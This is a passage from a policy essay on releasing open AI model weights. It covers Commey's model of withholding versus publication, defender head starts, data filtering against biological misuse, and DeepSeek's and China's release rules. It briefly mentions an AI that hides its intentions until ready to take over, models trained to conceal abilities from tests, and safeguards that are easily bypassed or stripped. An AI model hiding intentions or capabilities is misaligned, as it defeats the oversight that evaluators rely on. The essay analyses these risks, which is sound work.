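*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a February 2026 blog post that quotes this exchange, objects that his scenario seems to require worldwide surveillance of people who use open models, which no country could set up alone, even with the technology. The post also argues that models already show early signs of helping with biological weapons, while the powerful defensive systems do not exist yet.

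The trial in which beginners got little measurable help from models makes this last point less alarming, but the doubt about timing seems right. The measured lag of open models in cybersecurity is a matter of months. That is long enough for software companies to write many patches, but no worldwide vaccination campaign has ever been completed that quickly.

### If AI favours attack

Withholding a model that helps attackers more than defenders protects people only from attackers who could not otherwise get a similar one, and more people can get one as time passes. According to Pilz and colleagues, training an image classifier to a given accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Falling costs like these mean that withholding usually only delays the spread of a capability, even if nobody steals or publishes the weights.

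*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) considers a hostile state that already has an equally capable model. If an American developer withholds its own model, the state can still do everything it could before, but defenders may have worse tools. This holds even if the state gains far more from such a model than defenders would, because it has one either way. Withholding may still be right if keeping the model from less capable attackers and avoiding permanent losses are worth more than the protection that defenders give up.

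Withholding model weights is easier to justify in biology. It may prevent more harm there, because a disturbed individual without scientific training is unlikely to have another source of expert advice. It also hinders defenders less, because most defences against a pandemic depend more on trials, factories and equipment than on a better model.

### Who gains from a release

Commey's preprint turns this reasoning into a mathematical model with three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, may steal weights, distil a rival's model, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign release. Opportunistic attackers have few such options and depend on easy public access. The defenders are the many organisations and software maintainers without privileged access to the best models.

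Each group finds an adequate substitute at some average rate, λ, so the average wait is 1/λ. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 per year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, or waits of about 13 and 17 months. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). If q is how useful the model is to the group, an immediate release raises the group's expected capability at time t by

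q × e^(−λt)

A group that would have found a substitute by then gains nothing. The table shows the gains for q = 1.

| Group | After three months | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers (λ = 0.95) | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Defenders (λ = 0.70) | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Opportunistic attackers without a substitute (λ = 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Defenders gain more than sophisticated attackers here because defenders are slower to find a substitute. This is the best argument in the model for release, but opportunistic attackers gain the most. After three years, they have nearly all of the capability that the release has added.

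Under other assumptions, attackers can gain more than defenders. If sophisticated attackers had a rate of only 0.2 and defenders had a rate of 1.5, attackers would gain 0.82 after one year and defenders would gain 0.22. Attackers can also gain more even when they are faster than defenders, if the model is much more useful to them. In one of Commey's examples, the model is five times as useful to attackers, who gain 0.68 while defenders gain 0.61.

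The figure for opportunistic attackers is also uncertain, because it assumes that nobody else publishes a comparable model. If someone else did so after six months on average (λ = 2), these attackers' gain from the original release would be 0.14 after one year instead of 1.00. The case for keeping a model from them is therefore much stronger if other developers also withhold comparable models. Commey's model does not handle this well, because it treats each group's search for a substitute as independent, whereas a rival's open release would reach all three groups on the same day.

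### When the harm outweighs the protection

To compare these gains, we need to know how much harm they cause or prevent. Commey defines the exchange rate, ω, as the harm that a unit of capability causes in the hands of sophisticated attackers divided by the harm it prevents in the hands of defenders. Defence-dominance roughly means that ω is below one.

Suppose a unit of capability prevents 100 units of harm if defenders have it and causes 50 if sophisticated attackers have it. Then ω is 0.5, and AI favours defence by two to one. Using the one-year gains in the table, release prevents about 50 units of harm and helps sophisticated attackers cause 19. But if opportunistic attackers also cause 50 units of harm with each unit of capability, release helps them cause 50 more. Release then causes 69 units of harm and prevents about 50, even though AI favours defence.

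The result depends on how many opportunistic attackers there are and what they can do. If together they caused less than about 30 units of harm with the model, the release would prevent more harm than it caused.

Commey also compares release with control over the whole future, counting later years for less. In this simpler version of his model, harm rises in proportion to capability. Let H be the harm per year that sophisticated attackers would do with the model, and let G be the net yearly benefit of release from everything else. G includes better defence and other uses of the model, minus opportunistic misuse and a yearly charge for irreversible losses. His condition for preferring release can be rearranged as

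G > H × ρ/(λ + ρ)

Here λ is the sophisticated attackers' rate and ρ is the discount rate, which measures how quickly the future counts for less. Withholding prevents a share ρ/(λ + ρ) of these attackers' harm, which is about 27% with Commey's baseline values of λ = 0.95 and ρ = 0.35.

Suppose H is 100 and G is 25. Withholding prevents 27 units of harm a year and gives up 25 units of benefit, so it is slightly better than release. If sophisticated attackers could find a substitute a little faster, withholding would prevent less harm and release would be better. The threshold here is a rate of 1.05, or an average wait of just over 11 months. There is not always a threshold. However fast these attackers are, withholding is better if G is negative, and release is better if G is greater than H.

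The discount rate makes a large difference. At 0.35, harm a year from now counts for about 70% as much as harm today, and harm in ten years for only 3%. If the rate were 0.05, withholding would prevent only 5% of the sophisticated attackers' harm, because the years after they had found a substitute would count for more. Commey does not vary this rate in his main tests.

### Why every policy can come out best

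The full model compares four policies and allows a large gap in capability between attackers and defenders to cause disproportionately more harm than a small one. Commey tested 2,048 combinations of assumptions about substitutes, misuse, defensive benefits and other inputs, and also mapped the conditions under which each policy performs best.

| Policy | Conditions that favour it | Combinations in which it was best |
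|---|---|---|
| Controlled access through the developer | Severe opportunistic misuse, and sophisticated attackers who are slow to find substitutes | 18% |
| Selected defenders first, then publication | Fairly severe opportunistic misuse, but large benefits from wide access | 31% |
| Immediate publication with safeguards | Moderate opportunistic misuse, and many defenders who make good use of the model | 44% |
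| Immediate publication with minimal safeguards | Very little opportunistic misuse | 7% |

These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not the chances that each policy is right. Controlled access was best in 32% of combinations when he widened the ranges, almost level with safeguarded publication at 33%, but in 8% when he narrowed them. The assumed benefits of openness, such as privacy and competition, mattered at least as much as how fast attackers found substitutes.

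In the model, safeguards help even though sophisticated attackers can remove them. In the baseline, they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make defenders 13% less effective. But the framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai gives a reason to doubt the 62% figure. A skilled team can strip the safeguards from an AI model and publish the altered version for anyone to download. If people routinely did this, safeguards would deter few opportunistic attackers, and open release with safeguards would lose much of its advantage.

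The policies are also ranked by their value to society. A developer may rank them differently, because it does not bear all the harm that results from misuse or from defenders losing protection.

### The cost of not being able to undo it

Commey gives each policy a one-time penalty for losses that last because nobody can recall published weights. In the baseline, this irreversibility term is 0.38 for publication with safeguards, 0.52 for publication with minimal safeguards and zero for controlled access. The units have no meaning outside the model, but the relative sizes of the values matter.

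With these values, safeguarded publication beats controlled access by about 0.35. If the irreversible loss were 0.73 instead of 0.38, the two would tie, and above 0.73 controlled access would win. The irreversible loss never goes above 0.65 in Commey's main set of combinations, which may partly explain why safeguarded publication does so well there.

A rare catastrophe could easily make up the difference. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 350 units adds 0.35 to the expected cost. In the baseline, all the opportunistic misuse that would ever follow publication with minimal safeguards comes to about 1.8 units, so the catastrophe would have to be about 200 times as bad as all of that misuse together. It would be hard for a cyber attack to do that much damage, but perhaps not for a pandemic.

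The probability and severity of such a catastrophe are inputs to the model, so we can't use it to estimate how likely one is. The model also keeps the irreversible loss the same however soon others publish a comparable AI model, but in reality a permanent release adds less lasting risk if a rival is about to make one too.

### What nobody has measured

Commey calls his numbers illustrative and lists six things that someone would have to measure before using the model for a real decision:

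- how long sophisticated attackers need to obtain an adequate substitute by any route
- how long different defenders need to obtain one that they can legally use, and what it costs them
- how long it takes to turn access into protection that works and is in place
- how many attackers only a public release would enable, and how much harm they would do
- how much extra protection comes from having more defenders take part, and how the cost of turning a capability into protection compares with the cost of turning it into an attack
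- how often closed models refuse legitimate defensive work, how long an exception takes, and whether sensitive files can stay with the defender.

AISI's lag measures how long open developers took to match a closed model's results, not how long a particular criminal group or hospital would take to get a comparable model working. For example, Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after announcing the model, but recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it. A small hospital could download the weights the day they were published and still be unable to run the model a year later.

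The number of attackers that a release would enable may be the hardest to estimate. Zhang suggests that developers should at least describe the attackers they have in mind before they test a model. He proposes describing them by six characteristics, including technical skill, knowledge of the field, money and the time they are willing to spend. This would make it clearer which attackers a test result applies to, but not how many of them exist.

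### Waiting for the first serious incident

With so much unmeasured, one option is to allow open release until something goes wrong. Nvidia and others leaned towards this option in an open letter they signed in July, which asked for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". The blogger Scott Alexander made a fuller case in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026.

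Alexander is neutral about open weights, though he doubts that they can last. He argues that the public resists preparing for disasters but reacts strongly, perhaps too strongly, once a disaster has begun, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Campaigning for precautions therefore takes a lot of effort and usually fails, so he would reserve it for dangers where the first warning would come too late. He includes a takeover by a superintelligent AI among these, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready.

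He thinks criminal misuse is different. If hackers with open models did billions of dollars of damage, governments would ban such models long before the internet collapsed. In biology, he expects AI to make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An early attack might then kill two people instead of one, and governments would respond before anyone could destroy a town. He also notes that the median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups is zero. But a median is a poor guide to the rare attack that would matter most.

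Alexander thinks the strongest objection to his argument is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no attempts between the twofold and thousandfold stages. He replies that AI would probably make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone would alarm governments enough.

An invented example shows how much this reply matters. Going from twofold to a thousandfold takes about nine doublings, or three years if each takes four months. If someone attempts a serious attack once every five years on average, there is a 55% chance that those three years pass without an attempt, and so without a warning. If AI makes attempts five times as frequent, the chance falls to 5%. Even if there is an attempt, it warns of the danger from AI only if investigators find out that the attacker used AI, which is difficult if the model ran on a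 private computer.

Hacking may well provide an earlier warning, as Alexander expects. Governments may act before then. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report from July that the White House favoured banning particular Chinese models on national security grounds. But strong reactions do not always lead to lasting precautions. Covid-19 killed millions of people, yet many buildings still lack the air cleaning that would slow the next pandemic.

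Even a quick ban could stop only later releases, and people would keep the copies they already had. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

Waiting is therefore safe only if society can cope with every model published before the ban takes effect. In the example, suppose the first attack comes when the best open model doubles an attacker's effectiveness, and governments then need a year to agree on a ban. Effectiveness would double three more times in that year. If open developers kept publishing, a model that made attacks sixteen times as effective would still be in circulation after the ban.

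## Can defenders be given the benefit first?

Developers can publish a model's weights and still preserve some advantage for defenders, either by giving them a head start or by leaving dangerous abilities out of the published model. A head start helps most in software, while leaving abilities out looks more promising in biology.

### Buying time

A defender-first release gives selected defenders access to a model before the model or its weights become widely available. Project Glasswing followed this pattern, except that Anthropic kept the weights private. Its partners' head start would end when another developer published a comparable model.

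In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She argues that society should use this time to prepare, because it can't hold the capability back forever. Any fixed level of ability soon becomes cheap to match, and a terrorist needs only a fixed level. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, so inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land.

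Developers can lengthen the buffer by holding back open versions for a while, which Toner supports. Researchers can also lengthen it by predicting a capability before any model has it, so that preparation starts earlier. If they give a clear warning three months before a capability appears, and an open version follows five months after it appears, society has eight months to prepare instead of five.

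The preparations need not involve AI. Toner's examples include training the operators of critical infrastructure, planning for recovery from a large cyber attack and stockpiling protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already urged governments to work on reducing the harm from capabilities that have spread, partly because controlling the spread gets harder as more developers can build advanced models. A buffer can therefore be useful even where AI favours attack, because preparations such as buying respirators don't depend on AI helping defenders more than attackers.

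Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help beginners make known pathogens. The later trial with beginners detected no clear benefit from models, so her warning may have been early, but an early warning does little harm if the preparations are worth making anyway. She was less confident about the buffer if progress is very fast. A new technique might suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving almost no buffer.

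### How long a head start has to be

A head start helps only if defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. Let μ be the rate at which defenders put protection in place (so they need 1/μ years on average), λ, as before, the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ the time until publication.

The probability density for defenders finishing at time t is μe^(−μt), and the chance that attackers still have no substitute at that time is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up every moment from 0 to τ gives the chance that defenders finish in time:

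∫₀^τ μe^(−μt) × e^(−λt) dt = [μ/(μ + λ)] × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The fraction μ/(μ + λ) is the chance that defenders would finish before attackers if the developer never published. The other factor is the chance that at least one side finishes before publication. Commey derives the same formula.

Suppose defenders need six months on average (μ = 2), attackers find substitutes at Commey's baseline rate (λ = 0.95), and the developer waits half a year before publishing. Defenders then finish in time in about 52% of cases. Attackers find a substitute first in 25%, and the developer publishes before either happens in the other 23%. With Commey's baseline of μ = 2.5, defenders finish in time in about 60% of cases, but none of these rates comes from measurements.

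The table shows the chance of success for other windows and speeds, with λ still at 0.95.

| Average time defenders need | Two-week window | Three months | Six months | One year | No publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 14% | 57% | 74% | 80% | 81% |
| Six months | 7% | 35% | 52% | 64% | 68% |
| Two years | 2% | 10% | 18% | 26% | 34% |

Helping defenders work faster can do more than making everyone else wait longer. If the chance of success is 52%, doubling the window raises it to 64%, but doubling the defenders' speed raises it to 74%. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average and attackers only three months, so a one-year window succeeds 11% of the time and a longer one would hardly help.

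For this reason, Commey wants developers to tie publication to milestones, such as tested patches, protected systems and support for organisations that could not install the fixes alone. The best window in his baseline is 1.72 years, but he warns against treating this as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed. The window is also much longer than the four to seven months by which open models recently trailed closed ones in cybersecurity.

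The formula describes a single deployment, but a real release affects many organisations. If each of 1,000 organisations has a 52% chance of being protected in time, 480 will be late on average. The formula also ignores patches that do not work and selected defenders who leak the model. It probably overstates how much a short window helps, because it assumes that protection is as likely to arrive in the first week as in any later one. In practice, someone has to write, test and install a patch before an organisation is protected.

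### How Z.ai prepared for GLM-5.3

Anthropic's partners had a head start of about five months. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic post from September, that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. Their example was Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3, which can also build complete, working attacks without human help. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI, the American government's testing centre, also placed GLM-5.3 ahead of other open-weight models on cyber tasks.

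Z.ai had taken some precautions. It launched GLM-5.3 on its own servers on 14 August 2026 and promised the weights in about two weeks, after further safety evaluation, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. It had released the weights of some earlier versions immediately. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai at first restricted the most sensitive exploit features to vetted security partners.

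Z.ai had also worked with Chinese security teams to search open-source software for flaws. Expert review and the removal of duplicates left 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai considered more than 1,000 of them high or critical in severity, though My Big Plunge describes 1,097 as medium to high. Z.ai had made 53 public by the launch, and kept the details of the rest secret while it notified the projects. Ding and Anderson confirm in Business Standard that the company reviewed the model's security and warned affected organisations before publishing the weights in August.

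These warnings could help projects that had neither the money nor the hardware to use GLM-5.3 themselves. But the warnings covered only the software that Z.ai and its partners chose to search. Someone with the weights can search any other program they can get hold of, including one that a hospital wrote for itself.

Two weeks is also very short. If defenders need six months on average, the formula gives them a 7% chance of finishing in two weeks. They would have to average about 20 days to have an even chance. Some projects probably had longer, because Z.ai had already disclosed a few flaws by the launch and may have reported others. But the backlog from Anthropic's much longer programme suggests that most fixes take more than a few weeks.

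Attackers could also use the model during those two weeks through Z.ai's service, though with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques often got past these safeguards but failed against Claude's. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes Z.ai's guardrails as temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models most capable of exploiting flaws.

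Z.ai's preparations are still a useful precedent for how an open-weight developer can use its own model to look for flaws and report them before publishing the weights. But they don't show that the people who received the reports were ready when the weights came out.

### Who is left outside the gate?

Giving selected defenders a head start leaves other defenders waiting. Jaya Baloo, chief operating officer and security chief of the company Aisle, makes this objection in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, where "gating" means limiting a model to approved users. She argues that large companies and well-funded agencies can make up for lack of access with staff and money, while small firms and public bodies are short of both and could have used AI to compensate. Much of the software that everyone depends on also comes from very small teams.

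Baloo thinks policymakers hurt security teams more than they hinder attackers, who don't have to follow procurement rules. She compares gating to the American export controls on encryption in the 1990s, which she thinks mainly delayed defenders. The comparison is imperfect because encryption mostly protects, while a model that builds exploits is directly useful for attack.

*We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, an American think tank, argues that gating lets a few American companies and agencies decide who benefits from AI. Other countries saw the danger in June, when the White House barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers also complained that month, because Anthropic switched people to a weaker model without telling them when Fable 5 detected a suspected attempt to distil it. The company apologised within days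 and made the switch visible.

The Stimson Center also fears that gating diverts money and attention from better defences. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the government's cybersecurity agency while tightening control over models.

One reply is that these objections apply mainly to permanent restrictions. The Stimson Center concedes that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos Preview, and Toner, who opposes trying to stop the spread of dangerous capabilities indefinitely, supports delays to give defenders time. A restriction that ends after some months concentrates power less than a permanent one. But a company that earns money from exclusive access has a reason to keep concluding that the world is not ready for wider access, which is another argument for agreeing on milestones in advance.

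Another reply is that defenders without access to a restricted model still benefit from the work of those who have it. A clinic can install a safer version of Windows without using Mythos Preview itself. This helps less with software that nobody with access has checked. AI developers can reduce that problem by giving more people access, as Anthropic did when it extended Glasswing, but each additional recipient makes misuse or a leak more likely.

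Baloo herself gives the best reason for gating, which is that it can keep a capability from people who lack the expertise to attack without it. She is probably right that determined attackers will find substitutes, and she advises security chiefs to assume that such attackers already have capable models. But slowing down less expert attackers may still prevent many attacks.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel suggest that developers might one day compromise between gating and publication by sharing the weights of some models only with verified users, for approved purposes. A hospital or foreign ministry could then have a strong model with the privacy and independence of an open one. The arrangement would fail permanently if any recipient let the weights leak, so it might suit a few dozen well-protected organisations better than thousands of clinics.

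### Leaving the knowledge out

In biology, a buffer of five months is long enough to buy respirators but not to develop, test and deliver a vaccine. Developers therefore have more reason to leave dangerous biological knowledge out of a model they intend to publish. The usual safeguards only train a finished model not to output this knowledge, and a few hundred steps of further training can undo them.

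In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that never learned the knowledge would be harder to retrain. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text, using all of the text for some models and a filtered version for others.

The filter first used a program to flag documents that contained at least two technical terms linked to biological threats, which was about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. In the strict version of the filter, O'Brien and colleagues removed every flagged document. In a milder version, they ran a small AI classifier on the documents flagged in the last phase of training and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

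O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions about harmless facts related to biological threats. A model can do well without knowing much, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing randomly among the four options. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model judges each answer separately.

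On the harder version, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing, but they matched the unfiltered model on tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense. They also substantially resisted O'Brien and colleagues' attempts to teach them the missing material with about 300 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 training steps. By this measure, filtering worked more than ten times better than earlier methods.

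Filtering also held up under ordinary fine-tuning. People often fine-tune a model for innocent reasons, and this can weaken its safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, but it did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked.

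The filtered models' main weakness was that they answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a summary of a scientific paper along with each question. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no defence withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the information. A trained scientist who knows which papers to look for could therefore still use a filtered model, while a beginner might not know what to supply.

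There are other reasons for caution. The attempt to retrain the models took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and a well-funded attacker could try much harder. GLM-5.3 is more than 100 times as large as the models in the experiment, and a large model might work out some of the missing facts from the data that remains. The test measured knowledge of facts, which is only part of what someone needs in a laboratory. Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't help with models that developers have already published.

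O'Brien and colleagues also went further and taught the models false biology. This did not convincingly improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the dangerous subjects. The researchers suspect that the false texts made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

Modular training, which Anthropic has studied with AE Studio, aims to confine dangerous knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can remove. The developer could then publish the rest and keep the complete version for vetted scientists, without training two models. For this to make open release safer, the published part would have to pass the same tests as a filtered model: attackers should not be able to restore the missing knowledge easily, and the model should remain nearly as useful to other users.

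### Why this is harder for cyber skills

Filtering training data works in biology partly because the dangerous facts are concentrated in a small share of the text. The skills needed to attack software are harder to separate out because they overlap heavily with ordinary programming. A programmer who fixes a crash has to read unfamiliar code, work out how the program reached a bad state and test the explanation. Someone building an exploit does much the same, then uses the bad state to take control. A model developer could remove descriptions of past attacks from the training data, but removing everything that teaches these skills would also make the model bad at programming.

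GLM-5.3 seems to show how attack skills can grow along with programming skills. Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and made all the improvements through further training. The company writes in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up this training. But according to the Vietnamese outlet Kiến Thức's report *AI Trung Quốc bất ngờ “học” cách tìm lỗ hổng*, Z.ai had added data and exercises on finding flaws, so some of the improvement was deliberate, even if its size surprised the company.

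Z.ai's own results suggest that finding flaws and exploiting them can still develop at different rates.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best closed model in Z.ai's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (developing exploits) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (869 exploitation tasks, six-hour limit) | 39 | 130 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models at finding flaws but was well behind them at exploiting those flaws. A developer might therefore train a model to find and repair flaws while giving it less practice at building attacks. This wouldn't fully separate defence from attack, because defenders also use exploits. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real and shows how urgent it is, which helps maintainers who already receive more reports than they can check. Baloo similarly says that defenders can't decide what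 to fix first without understanding the attack.

### Models with less offensive ability

Some Chinese developers tried to separate defensive from offensive capabilities in autumn 2026, after their government proposed banning exports of AI tools capable of serious attacks. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. They describe recent models from these companies and Alibaba as weaker at attack and better at defence. Alibaba also withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model.

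Ding and Anderson give no test results for these models, and a low score on a hacking test would not prove that a model lacks the ability to attack. The model may score badly because it never learned to attack, or because its developer trained it not to show what it can do. Someone with the weights could probably reverse that training cheaply. A good test would involve retraining the model for attack before measuring its ability, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It would also measure how well the model still finds and repairs flaws, since the developer might have weakened those skills too.

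Xiaojian Li, the founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material from the training data was a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but that no existing method could eliminate the risk. Removing the material also protects people only if attackers can't get the same ability elsewhere. Anyone who wants the skills that Tencent removed from Hy4 can still get them by downloading GLM-5.3.

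## How is it decided which weights are published?

The developer usually decides. Neither American federal law nor European law requires permission to publish weights, and China's proposed licences would be nearly automatic for open releases. None of these rules makes publication depend directly on whether a model helps attackers or defenders more. Companies and governments judge that indirectly, using measures such as the model's size or how it compares with existing models.

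### DeepSeek's three levels

In December 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on systemic risks, meaning severe and widespread harm from the most capable models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) lists four areas of risk: cyber attacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. DeepSeek rates each model separately in each area, so a model that is mediocre overall can still face strict conditions because of what it can do in one.

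The table follows the Chinese technology site IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, which describes the levels in most detail.

| Level | The model's ability in an area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may publish |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Comparison with the company's red lines, strict measures to reduce risk, a test without safeguards, and explicit approval; DeepSeek also considers releasing in stages |
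| L3 | At or above the global frontier | No publication unless DeepSeek documents that the remaining risk is far enough below its red lines |

Inc. Russia reports that an internal ethics committee approves models at L2, and that a model is placed in L3 if it reaches the frontier in even one area. If an L3 model lacks the required margin, DeepSeek can delay it, publish a different version or limit some of its abilities. It can also offer the model on its own website while keeping the weights private, because it approves website access and the release of weights separately.

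This is a large change for DeepSeek, which Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised a year earlier for skipping safety testing on its v3.2 model, though that model was probably too weak to be dangerous. Leading Chinese companies in general rarely published safety test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine of them and found that only 3.6%, or about 31, had published results, according to the Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*.

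### What the levels leave open

L1 is a marginal-risk rule. DeepSeek assumes that a weaker model adds little risk if a stronger open model is already available, whether AI favours attack or defence. But a weaker model can add risk if it is much cheaper to run, because criminals who can't afford the best open model might be able to use the second best. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for example, is much cheaper to run than GLM-5.2.

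The rule also depends on what other developers do. If a rival published a model that could help someone start a pandemic, DeepSeek could publish a slightly weaker one at L1, without the red-line comparison that L2 requires.

The boundary between L2 and L3 also moves. Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model that matches the best closed models at cyber attacks, but DeepSeek can't show the required margin. If closed models then improve for six months, its model falls to L2, where the conditions are looser, even though it is just as capable as before. This makes some sense in software, where defenders may have used the better closed models to fix flaws during those six months, but little sense in biology, where defences take much longer to develop.

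The level may also depend on the choice of test. GLM-5.3, for example, matched the best closed models at finding software flaws but not at exploiting them. Under DeepSeek's policy, such a model would be at L3 if the company relied on a test of finding flaws and at L2 if it relied on a test of exploiting them.

When DeepSeek tests a model it may publish, it turns off the filters used in its online service. This is sensible, but a test that only turns off the filters would not show what capabilities an attacker could add by retraining the model. OpenAI tried to measure those capabilities with gpt-oss.

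The largest uncertainty is the margin of safety. DeepSeek sets the red lines, measures the distance to them and keeps the record internally. According to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, the company says it bases the red lines mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion still at an early stage. That is honest, since nobody can reliably calculate the danger from a new model. But a company that wants to publish could choose lenient red lines, and outsiders would have no record to check.

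### China's draft export rules

The Chinese government had begun to tighten its own rules two months earlier. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control list. According to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), 23 of them concern AI. The ministries would ban the export of six and require a licence for the other 17.

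The ministries proposed to ban AI technology that generates malicious code, adapts it to avoid detection and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI that helps people find software flaws would need only a licence. This approach works best if attack tools are easy to tell apart from dual-use tools. A general model such as GLM-5.3 can find a flaw, build the exploit and write the patch, so it isn't obvious which of the two rules would cover it.

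Other entries cover the weights and private technical details of large models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would need a licence if it met any one of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train it
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten on some measure, such as performance, safety or how much people use it.

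No released Chinese model is thought to have met the first condition by October, since the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Only four had met the second, including Kimi K3. More will meet it, because Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The third condition is vague, because rankings disagree and a popular but harmless model could meet it.

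ChinaTalk regards these conditions mainly as protection for Chinese intellectual property. They do little to identify dangerous models. A developer could avoid one by staying just below two trillion parameters, and a small model trained on dangerous biology could meet none of the three.

The ministries also proposed to make open release easy. In a statement reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the Ministry of Commerce said that exports through open-source release would qualify for automatic licences, which it would issue almost as soon as a company applied. Weights that are already public would need no licence. These concessions give developers a reason to publish large models before the rules take effect. But a model that falls under the ban on attack tools could not get an automatic licence, because licences are available only for restricted technologies.

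Consultation on the proposal ended on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published on 3 December, still describes it as a draft. However, one part has been in force since 16 October. It requires companies to register with the Ministry of Commerce before exporting any of the listed technologies, for example by licensing a model's weights to a foreign customer. It is unclear whether they must also register before posting weights online for anyone to download. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that the range of activities companies must register is still unsettled.

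### Restraint before the rules are final

Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot became more cautious soon after the proposal. According to Ding and Anderson, Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, told an audience in Hong Kong that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological abilities, would become strong enough to do real harm.

The order of events doesn't prove that the draft caused the change. Alibaba may have kept the weights of its flagship Qwen model private because it can earn more from a model that customers must rent. Companies may also have worried about attacks like Vapor Panda's, in which hackers used a DeepSeek model. Charles Li of the security firm TeamT5 thinks Beijing increasingly sees cyber abilities as strategic assets. If he is right, the government may want to keep strong models away from foreign defenders as much as from foreign criminals.

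China has not turned against open weights in general. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers had predicted since January 2025 that developers would be forced to close their models, yet open releases continued. Alibaba itself published the weights of a smaller Qwen4 model in early December, according to TechNode.

### The United States: monitoring, then licences

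In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Department of Commerce, advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not yet restrict them. It judged the evidence insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in future. It recommended that the government collect evidence on marginal risks and benefits and be ready to act if the risks grew.

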